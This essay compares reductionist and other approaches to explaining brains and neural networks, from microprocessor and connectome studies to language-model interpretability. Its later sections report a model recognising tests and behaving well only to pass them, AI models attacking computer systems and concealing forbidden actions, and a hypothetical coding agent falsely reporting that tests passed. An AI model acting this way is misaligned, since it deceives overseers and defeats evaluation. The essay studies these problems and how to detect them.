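It is hard to judge how much understanding the methods of neuroscience provide, because nobody knows the right answers about the brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502. It was the processor in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's video game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and built a simulation accurate enough to run old games. Jonas and Kording treated starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours, and a transistor switching on as the equivalent of a neuron firing.

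Engineers explain the chip in layers. Transistors form logic gates, and gates form larger units, such as adders and the registers that hold numbers. These units carry out instructions that the chip reads from memory one at a time. The methods from neuroscience revealed many patterns but little of this organisation.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups that store values, invert signals or control registers | How these groups work together to compute |
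| Disabling transistors one at a time | 1,560 that all three games need, 200 that two need and 186 that only one needs | What the transistors do, which is never specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the screen | A few that respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | These transistors do not directly control brightness |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
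| Testing whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Summarising all the activity as six patterns | The clock signal and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

The second row is the most instructive, because it resembles experiments that damage part of a brain. A simple adder has two inputs and two outputs. One output is on when exactly one input is on, like the staircase light, and the other, the carry, is on when both are. In binary, 2 + 1 is 10 + 01 = 11, which needs no carry, but 3 + 1 is 11 + 01 = 100, which does. Suppose one game has to add 2 and 1 as it starts, and another has to add 3 and 1. Damage to the carry would stop only the second game, and a researcher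 might think the carry was the part responsible for that game.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from chips in many ways. They tested the methods in fairly basic forms, and only while the games were starting up, with nobody playing. They think disabling transistors would have taught them much more if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was running. They also think they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them.

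The study is therefore evidence against certain methods, not against explaining a system by its parts. The chip is even an encouraging example for reductionists, because its behaviour can be completely explained in terms of transistors, and engineering students learn that explanation. But Jonas and Kording had every connection, every signal and an exact simulation, and could change any part, yet their methods did not lead them to that explanation.

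### What the worm's wiring predicts

The closest biological equivalent of the chip's wiring diagram is a connectome, a map of the connections between an animal's neurons. For decades, biologists have had one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well it predicts the way signals spread. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. In 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the possible pairs, and found that a signal reliably passed from one neuron to the other in 1,310 of them. They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome. Pairs that the simulation expected to respond strongly did tend to respond more than others, but overall the predictions were poor. The usual measure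 of fit is

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions)/(squared errors from always guessing the average).

Perfect predictions give 1. The connectome's predictions gave a value below 0, so guessing the average response for every pair would have done better.

Wiring predicts neurons' responses badly partly because anatomy doesn't always show what a connection does. One neuron, AFD, has the chemical machinery to inhibit another, AIY, but excites it through a different chemical. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, though still badly.

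A later model, described in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, did far better by learning the strengths of the connections from recordings. It allows a connection only where the worm has a synapse. For worms it had not been fitted to, its predictions correlated with the real responses 92 per cent as strongly as responses in one group of worms correlated with those in another. If the correlation between the two groups were 0.50, for example, the correlation between the predictions and the real responses would be about 0.46. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that the worm lacks did not improve the predictions.

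This need not conflict with the evidence for signals outside the synapses, because a fitted strength can include the effect of a drifting chemical if the two neurons also share a synapse or are linked through other neurons. The wiring carries a lot of information about how signals spread, but researchers could use that information only after measuring the signals.

Three recent papers fit this picture. *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025) compared the most highly connected groups of neurons in the wiring with those in the measured signals, and found that only one pair of neurons, AVEL and AVER, belonged to both. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models about 15 neurons that control crawling, with inputs from more than 100 others. Once fitted to recordings, the model reproduced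 the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts the movements of the worm's body directly from neural recordings. Its model treats neurons as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known, so it doesn't need an account of how they affect each other.

### What the fly's wiring predicts

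Researchers have used the wiring of the fruit fly's brain to predict some of its behaviour with very little fitting. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,000 neurons. They took the connections from the connectome and each neuron's likely transmitter from images, and adjusted only one number, the strength given to every synapse.

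They used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds with, and then activated each type in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would work, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also worked, so the model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95 per cent. Predicting that no type would work would have been right for 92, or 87 per cent, so it is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 types that worked, with only one false alarm.

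The model's failures are informative too. One neuron type, Phantom, probably works by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits feeding. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied this model's published settings to 172,433 neurons of a fly's brain and nerve cord, without adjusting anything. They first tested 15 pathways whose effects biologists already knew. Seven passed, meaning that the signal got through, disappeared when the researchers rewired the network at random, and had an effect that met the criterion they had set in advance. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input. The pathway for a fly's escape jump failed because the neuron that triggers the jump acts on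 its motor neuron mainly through electrical connections, which the map leaves out. When the researchers added these by hand, the pathway worked.

They then connected the network to a simulated body and put it in nine walled arenas with 32 odour sources in total. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the sources. When they rewired the network at random but kept each neuron's number of connections the same, the fly reached 18 per cent.

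A hand-written rule steered the fly. It compared the odour on the fly's left and right to choose a direction, while the network supplied a number for how strongly to approach. That number was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the rewired network. In a separate arena with three sources, the rewired fly reached 0.10 sources on average, but 2.55 when the researchers fixed the number at 1.44. The wiring therefore explains the signal to approach, but not how the fly found its way. The fly also needed its senses. When the researchers started it facing a slightly different direction and replayed its earlier leg commands, it reached only 2 per cent of the sources.

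A connectome also leaves out how excitable each type of cell is and how fast it learns, and a modeller's choices about these can reverse a conclusion. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, compared the real wiring of a fly's memory centre with wiring shuffled between types of cell. On a memory test where 1 is perfect, the real wiring scored 0.09 higher when Liu tuned each version freely, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from flies. With the mix of active cells that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all, so something else in the model must be wrong. Other findings held under every way of tuning, such as that separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment improve learning. The review *Connectomes* calls a simulation of this kind "a twin of the wiring", run under assumptions about everything else.

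### One circuit in a language model

Researchers who study a language model don't face these gaps, but they still lack an explanation of how it produces a particular answer. They look for one in circuits. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as the smallest set of features and connecting weights in a network that can perform a task.

As Friedman and Duede explain, circuit tracing begins with a replacement model. Researchers build it by swapping parts of the original model for simpler components trained to give the same outputs with far fewer active features. They can then follow which features activate which others on the way to an answer.

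In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". The trace had three main steps:

1. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "it" became active.
2. Together with features for the carrot, they activated features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written a word of the second line.
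3. These features affected both the last word and the words leading up to it, which described a hunger like that of a starving animal.

A trace through the replacement model might not match how the original works, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the end of the first line, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" there, it wrote a different line that ended in "green". Since the earlier words changed to suit the new ending, the model had not simply chosen a rhyme when it reached the last word.

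This is a good explanation of one line of verse. But the researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples came from those successes. Even those traces covered only part of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't explain why the model attended to the words it did, because it takes attention (the movement of information between words) as given.

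A successful trace also does not settle how to describe the model psychologically, because people who accept every step of it can still disagree about whether the model intended to write "rabbit". Friedman and Duede discuss the objection that an intention is supposed to commit a person to one option, whereas the rhyme the model does not choose still affects how it completes the line. They answer that people often keep a second plan in mind and let it influence how they carry out the first.

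Control requires much less than this. The researchers who amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature didn't need to know how the model composed its sentences. But knowing where something happens may not be enough for control. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) suggest that researchers failed to edit facts reliably where they had located them because they had not worked out, step by step, what those parts of the model do.

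### Several explanations of one network

Even a tested explanation may not be the only one that fits. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network's internal states, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

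The first staircase network, network A, can illustrate two of these results. Its output is on if h1 − h2 is at least 1, where h1 fires if at least one switch is up and h2 fires if both are. Suppose we add a unit h3 that is an exact copy of h1, and turn the output on if

h1 + h3 − 2 × h2 ≥ 1.

The light still works as before, and it keeps working if we remove just h1 or just h3. A researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that produces this behaviour will therefore find two: h1 with h2, and h3 with h2. Both are sufficient, so a test of sufficiency cannot rule either out. Since h1 and h3 are both active in the intact network, a better explanation would mention both and say that either is enough with h2.

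Other rival accounts are incompatible. In the original network A, h1 + h2 always equals the number of switches that are up. One researcher might say that the network counts the switches that are up and turns the light on when the count is exactly one. Another might say that it tests whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, and turns the light on when the first test succeeds and the second fails. The two accounts agree for every position of the switches, but they disagree if we set h1 to 0 and h2 to 1 by hand, a state that the switches never produce. The count is then one, so the first account implies that the light should be on, while the second implies that it should be off. The light is off because h1 − h2 is −1, so the first account is wrong.

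Researchers can also use recordings to choose between rival models. Liu describes networks that other researchers had built from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained to detect motion. The networks fell into groups, and in two of these groups the same type of cell responded most strongly to opposite directions of motion. The two groups had average errors of 5.297 and 5.316, so researchers could hardly choose between them by their scores on the task, but could do so by recording from that type of cell in a real fly.

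Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts. For instance, the method that finds features in language models can return a few broad ones or many narrow ones, depending on the researcher's settings. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a division by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. Their advice is sensible for deciding how finely to divide a network, since a broad feature and the narrow ones within it can all be real. But it doesn't make every explanation acceptable, because two accounts that imply different results for the same intervention can't both be right.

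### Behaviour before mechanism

Both accounts of network A came from people who already knew that it controlled a light. John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that neuroscientists always need this kind of knowledge, and that they have to analyse behaviour before they can recognise the mechanism that produces it. One of their examples, as Friedman and Duede report, is that nobody who studied an ostrich feather on its own would discover that birds fly, or that feathers are useful for flying. But once we have seen birds flap their wings, we know what to look for in a feather.

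Their other example comes from real research. Some fish sense objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field, and when two of them meet, each changes its field so that they do not interfere. Researchers studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When scientists later watched the fish catch prey, they learned that signals covering the whole body come mostly from other fish, while prey produces signals that cover only a small area. They then applied signals of this smaller kind and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

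Vilas and colleagues give a similar example from the human brain. Neuroscientists had long known which circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood what each part did much better after proposing the steps that processing speech requires.

A reductionist can reply that all this concerns the order of discovery. Researchers learned which experiment to do by watching the fish, but the filter they found explains how the fish tells the signals apart. The gas law was also discovered before the theory it reduced to.

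The reply is right about how the fish does it, but it doesn't explain why the fish has a filter that separates wide signals from narrow ones. That depends on the difference between prey and other fish, which isn't in the cells and remains part of the explanation after the discovery. A reductionist can accept this, though, because the difference, like Marr's point about brightness and edges, concerns the animal's surroundings and not its psychology.

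The description of the behaviour also matters after the discovery because it specifies which behaviour the mechanism explains. Jonas and Kording disabled thousands of transistors and got misleading results partly because "starting up Donkey Kong" isn't a single operation of the chip. "Adding two numbers" is a single operation, and someone who had started with it could have found the parts that do it. Krakauer's argument is therefore a strong objection to studying neurons without studying behaviour, but a much weaker objection to reduction, since most reductionists expect to explain behaviour that psychologists have already described carefully.

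### What each case supports

The four achievements come apart in the systems that researchers have studied most completely.

| System | Simulation | Prediction | Control | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | Exact | By running the simulation | Researchers can change any transistor | Complete for engineers, slight from the methods of neuroscience |
| Worm | Some activity, after fitting to recordings | Good for responses to stimulation, after fitting | Researchers can activate chosen neurons | Partial, for some circuits |
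| Fly | Some behaviour, with hand-written rules | Good for which neurons extend the proboscis | Activating those neurons extends it | Partial, for pathways such as taste and escape |
| Language model | Exact | By running the model, or from a trace for some changes | Good for some topics and rhymes | Partial, for about a quarter of the prompts in one study |

For the worm and the fly, a reductionist can still say that better measurements will bring better understanding, and the improvement in the worm models supports this. A reductionist can't say the same about the chip or the language model, because nothing about them was left to measure. The researchers lacked a correct description of what the parts were doing, such as adding numbers or preparing a rhyme. That description doesn't always have to come from psychology, since "adding" is an engineering term. But "preparing a rhyme" is closer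 to how psychologists describe people, and Lindsey and colleagues needed a description like it to say what the features in their trace were for.

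## What each position recommends for studying artificial neural networks

Philosophers developed the three positions with brains in mind, but each has consequences for how to study an artificial network. A reductionist should try to break the whole network down into parts until they explain its behaviour. An eliminativist should describe the network in whatever terms best predict its behaviour, without assuming that human concepts fit. Someone who accepts limited explanation should choose particular questions, use whatever tools answer them, and study behaviour as well. Interpretability researchers seldom say which position they hold and mostly give practical reasons for what they do, so a research programme can fit a position that its researchers have never endorsed.

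### Reverse engineering a whole network

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic hoped to reverse engineer language models, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). In the more detailed plan that Anthropic (2023) described, researchers would break a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, work out what each does and how they interact, and then reason about the behaviour of the entire network.

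This fits reduction well and even has a counterpart to bridge laws. A compiled program usually keeps its operations but loses the programmer's variable names, so someone who recovers the operations still has to discover that a certain number is a customer's age. Researchers who recover a network's operations likewise have to find out what its parts stand for.

The plan starts with choosing the parts. In 2023 Anthropic thought that a network's hidden units, which researchers call neurons, were the wrong parts to choose, even though they are the obvious candidates. Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of unrelated things. One neuron in the image network Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

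The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts:

- cats: (1, 0)
- cars: (−0.5, 0.87)
- violins: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's direction, add up the products and replace a negative total with zero. A picture of a cat, a car or a violin then scores 1 for its own concept and 0 for the other two. The scheme starts to fail if a picture contains both a cat and a car, because each then scores only 0.5, but a network can tolerate this if the two seldom appear together. We can't tell from the first neuron alone whether a picture shows a car or a violin, because its activity is −0.5 for both.

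If networks work like this, researchers have to find the directions before they can study anything else. They developed sparse autoencoders, which produce lists of learned features, to do this.

### Whether neurons are the right parts after all

Nick Cammarata, who helped find the early evidence for superposition, now thinks that he and others misread it. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that Inception v1 was hard to interpret mainly because of flaws in its design and weak tools. He retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version were.

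He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the explanation, the small networks should have packed unrelated things into the same neuron instead.

For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function and 7 per cent have two related functions, while 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He thinks many neurons that look polysemantic began with a single function and branched out from it during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence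 "iy".

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. Under a loose enough definition, almost any neuron would seem to have one, so the experiments with Inception v1 are better evidence than the audit.

Other researchers avoid part of this problem by looking at what a neuron does to the rest of the network. A neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed vector by its activity and adds the result to the running vector that later layers use, so it pushes the model along the same line whatever activated it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron that is active both when a text concerns the writer of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In both cases, the neuron makes the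 model more likely to write "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the contributions with the J-lens, which estimates how activity in a middle layer affects the words a model goes on to produce by averaging over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of these positions add enough noise to distort the average. The 1 per cent figure therefore depends on the lens's accuracy, though Shone and Dunlap also checked their ideas by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers.

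In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. They had AI agents experiment on the neurons of a Qwen model and write the descriptions. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text rarely matches a specific description, such as one about Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

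They also found that the model depends on few neurons at a time. Keeping only the strongest 7.8 per cent of the tested neurons for each piece of text raised the model's prediction error by 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has roughly 35 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold (35 × 21.5/37.9 ≈ 20). An explanation of one word that mentions every important neuron would therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron were perfectly clear.

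This is a bigger problem for complete reverse engineering than the few neurons that remain obscure. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. That seems too harsh now that two technical studies support parts of it. But a reductionist needs to know how the parts combine to produce behaviour, and a list of what individual neurons do doesn't explain that.

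### Describing networks in new terms

Eliminativists would be suspicious of such a dictionary for another reason. People or language models wrote every entry in English, so the dictionary can't contain a concept that English lacks. If a description repairs 73 per cent of the damage, the rest might be noise, or it might be something the neuron does that our words don't capture. Labels can also look good when a network has learned nothing, since sparse autoencoders can do well on common automatic measures even when researchers apply them to networks with random weights.

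No major programme describes itself as eliminativist. The closest fit is research on the geometry of activation vectors, which resembles Paul Churchland's idea that brains work by transforming patterns. In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, two Goodfire researchers describe the company's shift from using sparse autoencoders to studying geometric structure. Anthropic has likewise described the geometry a model uses to keep count of the length of a line of text. The model represents the count as a position along a curve rather than as a separate symbol for each number.

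But researchers could recognise the curve only because they knew that the model had to count something. They replaced a common-sense idea of how the count is stored but kept the idea that there is a count, so they revised the common-sense account rather than eliminating it.

Research on the chess program AlphaZero comes nearer to finding new concepts. Researchers looked for positions that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters could not, and used them to teach grandmasters a strategic idea that the program had found for itself. The grandmasters said they had learned something. So starting without human concepts can lead to useful new ones, and people may be able to learn them. But the result doesn't support eliminating beliefs, because a chess player who learns a new idea has new beliefs about chess, and we can describe AlphaZero as using an idea that we lacked.

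The eliminativist policy is most useful as a precaution. A researcher who looks only for "honesty" or "fear" in a network will probably find something that matches, much as Priestley identified oxygen as "dephlogisticated air". She can therefore check whether a description without the human word predicts the network's behaviour better.

### Partial tools for chosen questions

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from complete reverse engineering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that the team was disappointed by how little progress such work, including its own, had made. Sparse autoencoders left an error that showed no sign of disappearing. Models often compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Many important behaviours now involve long chains of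 reasoning and repeated use of software tools, which are much harder to trace than a single answer.

The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations for a pair of prompts that differed in whether they suggested a test. If h₁ is the vector for the prompt that did and h₀ the vector for the prompt that did not, the method replaces each later activation vector h with

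h − α(h₁ − h₀),

where α sets the strength of the change. With this change, the model misbehaved at a rate of about 8 per cent. Nobody needed to know how the model recognises tests. The change might have had side effects that caused some of the misbehaviour, and Google DeepMind names this as a central difficulty for such work.

Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. The team had also expected them to help classifiers cope with unfamiliar text, but they mostly didn't. The team still values them for finding things nobody thought to look for.

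Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team has also moved away from its main aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of networks. It now concentrates on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models are thinking at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so people who read only what it writes may miss more. Another reason is that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has to find out why.

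Some of the new tools turn activity into words. An NLA, for example, uses one network to describe an activation vector in ordinary language and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents without NLAs, and they didn't need the data that had caused it. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

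Both programmes fit limited explanation, especially its claim that explanations cover particular cases without adding up to a reduction. Lindsey's several levels of abstraction also fit McCauley's pluralism. But neither team says complete explanation is impossible, and Google DeepMind writes that it can't rule out success with more time and investment. A reductionist who wanted results soon could adopt the same policy. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, is more pessimistic. According to his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

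The policy has drawbacks. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, so researchers who must justify each project by its likely effects may miss the most important discoveries. This is a good argument for letting some people work on complete explanation, and Google DeepMind doesn't ask everyone to stop. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* raises the more practical question of how researchers would notice that their measurable task no longer reflects the goal it stands for. Google DeepMind's team recommends that researchers regularly test their own measures, but the review objects that the team doesn't say who should do this, when, or how.

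Partial tools can also miss the most important behaviour. After Claude models were involved in several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and its pre-release checks had not detected misbehaviour this severe.

### The charge of reductionism

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published before either of these announcements, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that the whole field is mistakenly reductionist. Networks are complex systems, and in their view we should not expect to understand such a system by starting from its smallest parts, just as meteorologists do not forecast a storm by following molecules. They recommended working from the top down, beginning with patterns across the network that correspond to its large-scale behaviour.

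Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to start from the smallest parts. Mechanisms exist at many levels, so a group of neurons, a direction in activity or a whole layer can be a part if what it does helps explain the behaviour. This fits their doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts.

They are right about what philosophers mean by a mechanism. An account of the heart as a pump is mechanistic even though it describes chambers and valves rather than molecules. But the reply defends a broader programme than the one many researchers were pursuing. The 2021 comparison with turning a compiled program into source code implied a nearly complete account built up from the details, and Google DeepMind's reasons for leaving that programme overlap with the critics' complaint. Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative also involves reading and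 changing a network's internals, so the two sides disagree mainly about which internals to start with.

The best unit for explaining a network still seems to depend on the purpose, so the new results on neurons may not count against Williams and colleagues, even though Cammarata thinks that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can combine many neurons, and there may be no single neuron that responds specifically to a harmful passage.

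### Is the model lying?

Suppose a coding agent tells its user that all the tests passed, after reading a log in which one failed. On a common definition, a speaker lies if she says something she believes is false and intends her listener to believe it. The agent's report is false, but it may not be a lie, because the agent may have misread the log or just written the sentence that usually ends such reports.

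The possibilities are easier to compare in a toy network with units K and P. K's activity is 1 if the log shows a failure and 0 otherwise. P's activity is 0.8 if the instructions promise a reward for success and 0 otherwise. The network reports a failure if K − P is at least 0.5, and otherwise reports that everything passed.

| Log | Reward for success | K | P | K − P | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
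| Failure | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | A test failed |
| Failure | Yes | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | All passed |
| No failure | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | All passed |
| No failure | Yes | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | All passed |

A reductionist would look for states that do what the belief and the intention are supposed to do, then try to derive the false report from them. K could be the belief, because it still registers the failure when the network reports none. P is a poor candidate for an intention to deceive, because nothing in the network represents what the user will think. So the reductionist would conclude that the toy network makes false reports but doesn't lie.

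In a real model, she would search for a state that represents the user's beliefs and check whether changing it changes the report. For instance, a lie would achieve little if the model represents the user as having already seen the log. She would accept that the model lied only if she could trace how these states together produced the report. This standard is hard to meet because even successful circuit traces leave out much of what a model does.

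An eliminativist would point out that the rule about K − P predicts all four reports, and that the word "lie" adds nothing to it. She would look for the quantities that best predict false reports across as many situations as possible, and accept a rule about those quantities as a complete answer. These quantities might not match our categories. If P were also active when the model wrote advertisements or flattered an impatient user, the useful category would include some lies and some things that are not lies.

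This could help an engineer who wants fewer false reports, but not a user who wants to know whether the agent deceived her. Anthropic's August 2026 definition of misalignment, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, combines the two approaches. It applies to a particular computation inside a model, whether or not the output looks bad, so a computation can be misaligned without matching any word like "lie". But the test is whether a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable, so people would still have to understand the computation in terms they care about.

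Someone who accepts limited explanation would begin with the narrower question of whether the agent's report contradicted information it had registered. She could train a probe on logs with known results, then vary the reward while keeping the log the same. If the probe detects the failure every time but the report changes with the reward, the agent probably didn't misread the log. She could accept that answer for this kind of task and investigate the agent's intention separately, for example by telling the agent that the user has already read the log.

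She would also have to check whether the agent suspected a test, because it might report honestly only when it did. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes how auditors used NLAs for this before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLAs found signs that the model suspected a test more than 5 per cent of the time, and in seven of those the model's output never mentioned it. The NLAs also found such signs about 4 per cent of the time in ordinary use, so a result barely above 5 per cent is weak evidence that the evaluation made the model suspicious.

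A detector that does well in the laboratory can still mislead. Google DeepMind warns that one might catch only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" and miss strategic deception. Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of lies, wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest reports, and examines 100,000 reports, of which 100 are lies. It flags 90 lies and 999 honest reports, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged reports are lies. An investigator should therefore treat a flag as a reason to run the agent again with a different reward or a better-informed user, not as proof that it lied.
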